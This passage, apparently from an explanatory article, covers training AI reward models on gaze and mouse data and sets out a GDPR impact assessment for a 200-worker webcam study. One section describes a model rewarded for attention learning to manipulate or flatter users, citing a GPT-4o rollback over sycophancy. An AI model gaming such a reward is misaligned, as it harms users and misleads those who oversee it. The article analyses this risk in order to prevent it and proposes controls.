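EyeSpy does not affect ordinary web pages, which show all their text in equal detail. A script that logs the mouse is a simpler way to learn roughly where people look on those pages.

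### Models trained on involuntary reactions

What a model learns from people's reactions can also be misused, even if the recordings never leak. Someone may look at an answer for a long time because it is useful, alarming or hard to follow. A model rewarded for long looks could learn to write all three kinds of answer.

Suppose an answer's reward r is the sum of its usefulness u and its power to hold attention for other reasons, h. If u and h are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, the usefulness we should expect from an answer with reward r is

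r × Var(u) / (Var(u) + Var(h))

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much something varies between answers. If both vary equally, an answer with a reward of 4 is on average only 2 points more useful than a typical one. If h has three times the variance of u, the expected usefulness drops to 1 point, and the other 3 points come from holding attention. Training on such a reward would improve the model's usefulness a little and its grip on readers a lot.

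Something similar has happened with deliberate feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. The company said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Users chose to give those ratings, but people can't easily withhold an involuntary reaction to a manipulative answer.

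Experiments with IFLLM and Zhang and colleagues' image system have shown that behaviour can steer a model, but neither project tested whether its model became manipulative. The risk was probably low in IFLLM, where the forest learned to predict workers' stated choices and the language models were trained on a fixed set of answers. It would be higher if a chatbot were rewarded directly based on users' live reactions and could keep trying new ways to produce them.

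An assistant that tracks someone's face and learns which topics keep them talking late at night is still hypothetical. The AI Act might already prohibit such an assistant if it used manipulative techniques that caused significant harm. That prohibition is separate from the Act's ban on inferring emotions at work.

Independent review is the most suitable control, because a product team may see longer conversations as a success. Before release, reviewers could compare a model trained on behaviour with one trained only on stated preferences. People would rate each model's answers immediately and again the next day. If the model trained on behaviour holds people's attention for longer but its next-day ratings are no better, the reviewers should be able to block its release. They should also check whether people remember the facts correctly, since an engaging answer can be wrong.

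### When an impact assessment is required

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The assessment is a written analysis of the risks and how the controller will address them. A controller that fails to carry out a required assessment can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

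EU regulators list nine signs of high risk in their guidelines and advise that two are usually enough to require an assessment. The table applies these signs to a study in which a company records the webcam gaze and mouse movements of 200 crowd workers.

| Sign of high risk | Does it apply to the study? |
|---|---|
| Evaluating people or predicting things about them | Probably, because the guidelines include predicting personal preferences |
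| Automated decisions with serious effects | No, as long as the recordings don't affect pay or approval ratings |
| Systematic monitoring | Yes |
| Sensitive data | Possibly, because gaze may reveal health or origin |
| Processing on a large scale | Probably not, with 200 people |
| Combining datasets | Not unless the company adds the platform's own information about workers |
| Vulnerable people | Arguably; the guidelines include people with little power to refuse, such as employees |
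| New technology | Yes |
| Preventing people from using a service or a right | No, if workers who refuse recording can do the same task |

Two signs clearly apply and several others might, so the company should carry out an assessment. It should also check its national regulator's list of processing that always requires one. If it has a data protection officer, it must ask for the officer's advice. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of the people it plans to record, for example by paying a few crowd workers to comment on the design.

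An assessment has four parts: a description of the processing and its purposes, an analysis of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, an analysis of the risks, and the measures that will reduce them. Below is a sketch of what each part might contain.

### Describing the study of 200 workers

The company wants to test whether webcam gaze improves a reward model that already uses mouse data. Each worker compares 26 pairs of answers at about 90 seconds per pair, so the recording lasts 39 minutes. At ten readings per second, this produces 23,400 gaze positions and as many mouse positions per worker, or about 4.7 million of each across all workers.

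The company chooses neutral topics, such as gardening and household repairs. Workers choose an answer and say how strongly they prefer it, but they type no questions and give no demographic details. The webcam images stay on the workers' computers, and the company receives only screen positions. It relies on explicit consent because it can't rule out that the gaze data reveal something about the workers' health.

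### Testing whether the recording is necessary

The 26 comparisons per worker give 5,200 pairs, roughly the number needed to detect a gain of 1.5 percentage points, the amount gaze appeared to add in IFLLM. With ten comparisons each, the study could reliably detect only gains of about 2.4 points or more, so it might record 200 people without answering its question. Even 5,200 pairs may be too few, because choices by the same worker tend to be similar and so provide less information than choices by different people.

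Longer recordings also make each worker easier to identify. The company could instead recruit 400 people for 13 comparisons each, which would halve the amount recorded from each person but expose twice as many people. The assessment should explain the choice. The smaller group seems reasonable if the recordings stay inside the company, but the larger one would be better if the company planned to share them.

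The company must also explain why it needs a camera at all, given that IFLLM's models improved more without gaze. It can reasonably justify the camera if its study is designed to test whether gaze helps. If it simply wants a better chatbot, its assessment should conclude that the camera stays off. In either case, it should first run a pilot with 20 informed volunteers. If the pilot finds that webcam gaze can't reliably show which of two answers someone is reading, there is no reason to record the other 180 participants.

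### Estimating the risks

The assessment covers risks to the workers, not to the company's reputation. It rates how likely and how serious each harm would be. Much of the rating is judgement, but some rough figures help.

An attacker with a reference recording of one worker would narrow the search to about 18 people if their software were as accurate as the headset check was with 20 seconds of one eye's line of sight. Accuracy might be higher or lower with a webcam, so the company should replace this figure with its own test result.

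If 14 of the 200 workers had dyslexia, software with the accuracy measured in EyeBench's hardest test would flag about 73 workers, only nine of whom would have dyslexia.

| Risk | Likelihood before controls | Severity | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers feel unable to refuse | High | Medium | Same task and pay without recording |
| The company or platform uses recordings to judge workers | Medium | High, because they could lose income | Separate storage; no sharing with the platform |
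| An unauthorised employee opens the recordings | Medium | Medium | Restricted accounts, weekly access tests and logs |
| Someone infers a health condition | Low | High | Written ban on inferring traits; early deletion of positions |
| A recipient identifies a worker | Unknown until tested | Medium | No release during the study |
| The camera films someone else in the room | High | Low if images stay on the device | Warning before recording; no stored images |

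### Choosing the controls

Each kind of data needs its own storage location, list of authorised people and deletion date. The retention periods below are examples, and the company should shorten any it can't justify.

| Data | Storage | Who has access | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam images | Memory of the worker's computer | Nobody at the company | Immediately after processing |
| Calibration model | Worker's browser | Nobody at the company | End of the session |
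| Gaze and mouse positions | Encrypted research server | Two named analysts | Three months after the last session |
| Summary features and choices | Separate research folder | Research team | 12 months after the last session |
| List linking codes to account numbers | Payment system | One administrator | 30 days after payment |
| Access logs | Security team's server | Independent reviewer | 12 months after the recordings |

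The random withdrawal code stays with each worker's positions and features, so the company can still delete them after it has destroyed the list of account numbers. Once the company deletes the positions after three months, nobody can compute new features from them, so it has to finish its identification tests and check its features by then. If it can't, it should explain the delay and set a new date, but it shouldn't keep the positions just because they might be useful one day.

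### What would stop the study

An assessment is of little use if no result could change the plan, so the company should write down its stopping conditions in advance. It should not start recording if:

- the platform won't allow equal pay for workers who refuse to be recorded
- an ordinary employee's account can open the recordings
- a trial shows that the company can't stop recording on every device within an hour
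- withdrawal codes fail to find all of a worker's data
- anyone wants the software to estimate workers' frustration, which could break the AI Act's ban.

Some problems are reasons to scale the study back rather than cancel it. If the pilot shows that reading times and scrolling predict preferences as well as full position data does, the company should record only reading times and scrolling. If its software can recognise workers from recordings made on a different day, the company should cancel any plan to publish their recordings.

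If someone gains unauthorised access to the recordings, the company should stop recording until the independent reviewer agrees that it has fixed the cause. The person who can order the stop should not have a deadline that depends on the data.

If the risk would remain high despite the controls, Article 36 requires the company to consult its regulator before it starts. The regulator has up to eight weeks to give written advice, can take six more if the case is complex, and can prohibit the study. The company must review its assessment if the risks change. For example, if it later wanted to use the 200 workers' recordings to train a chatbot for sale, it would have to reassess whether it needs the recordings and ask the workers for new consent.
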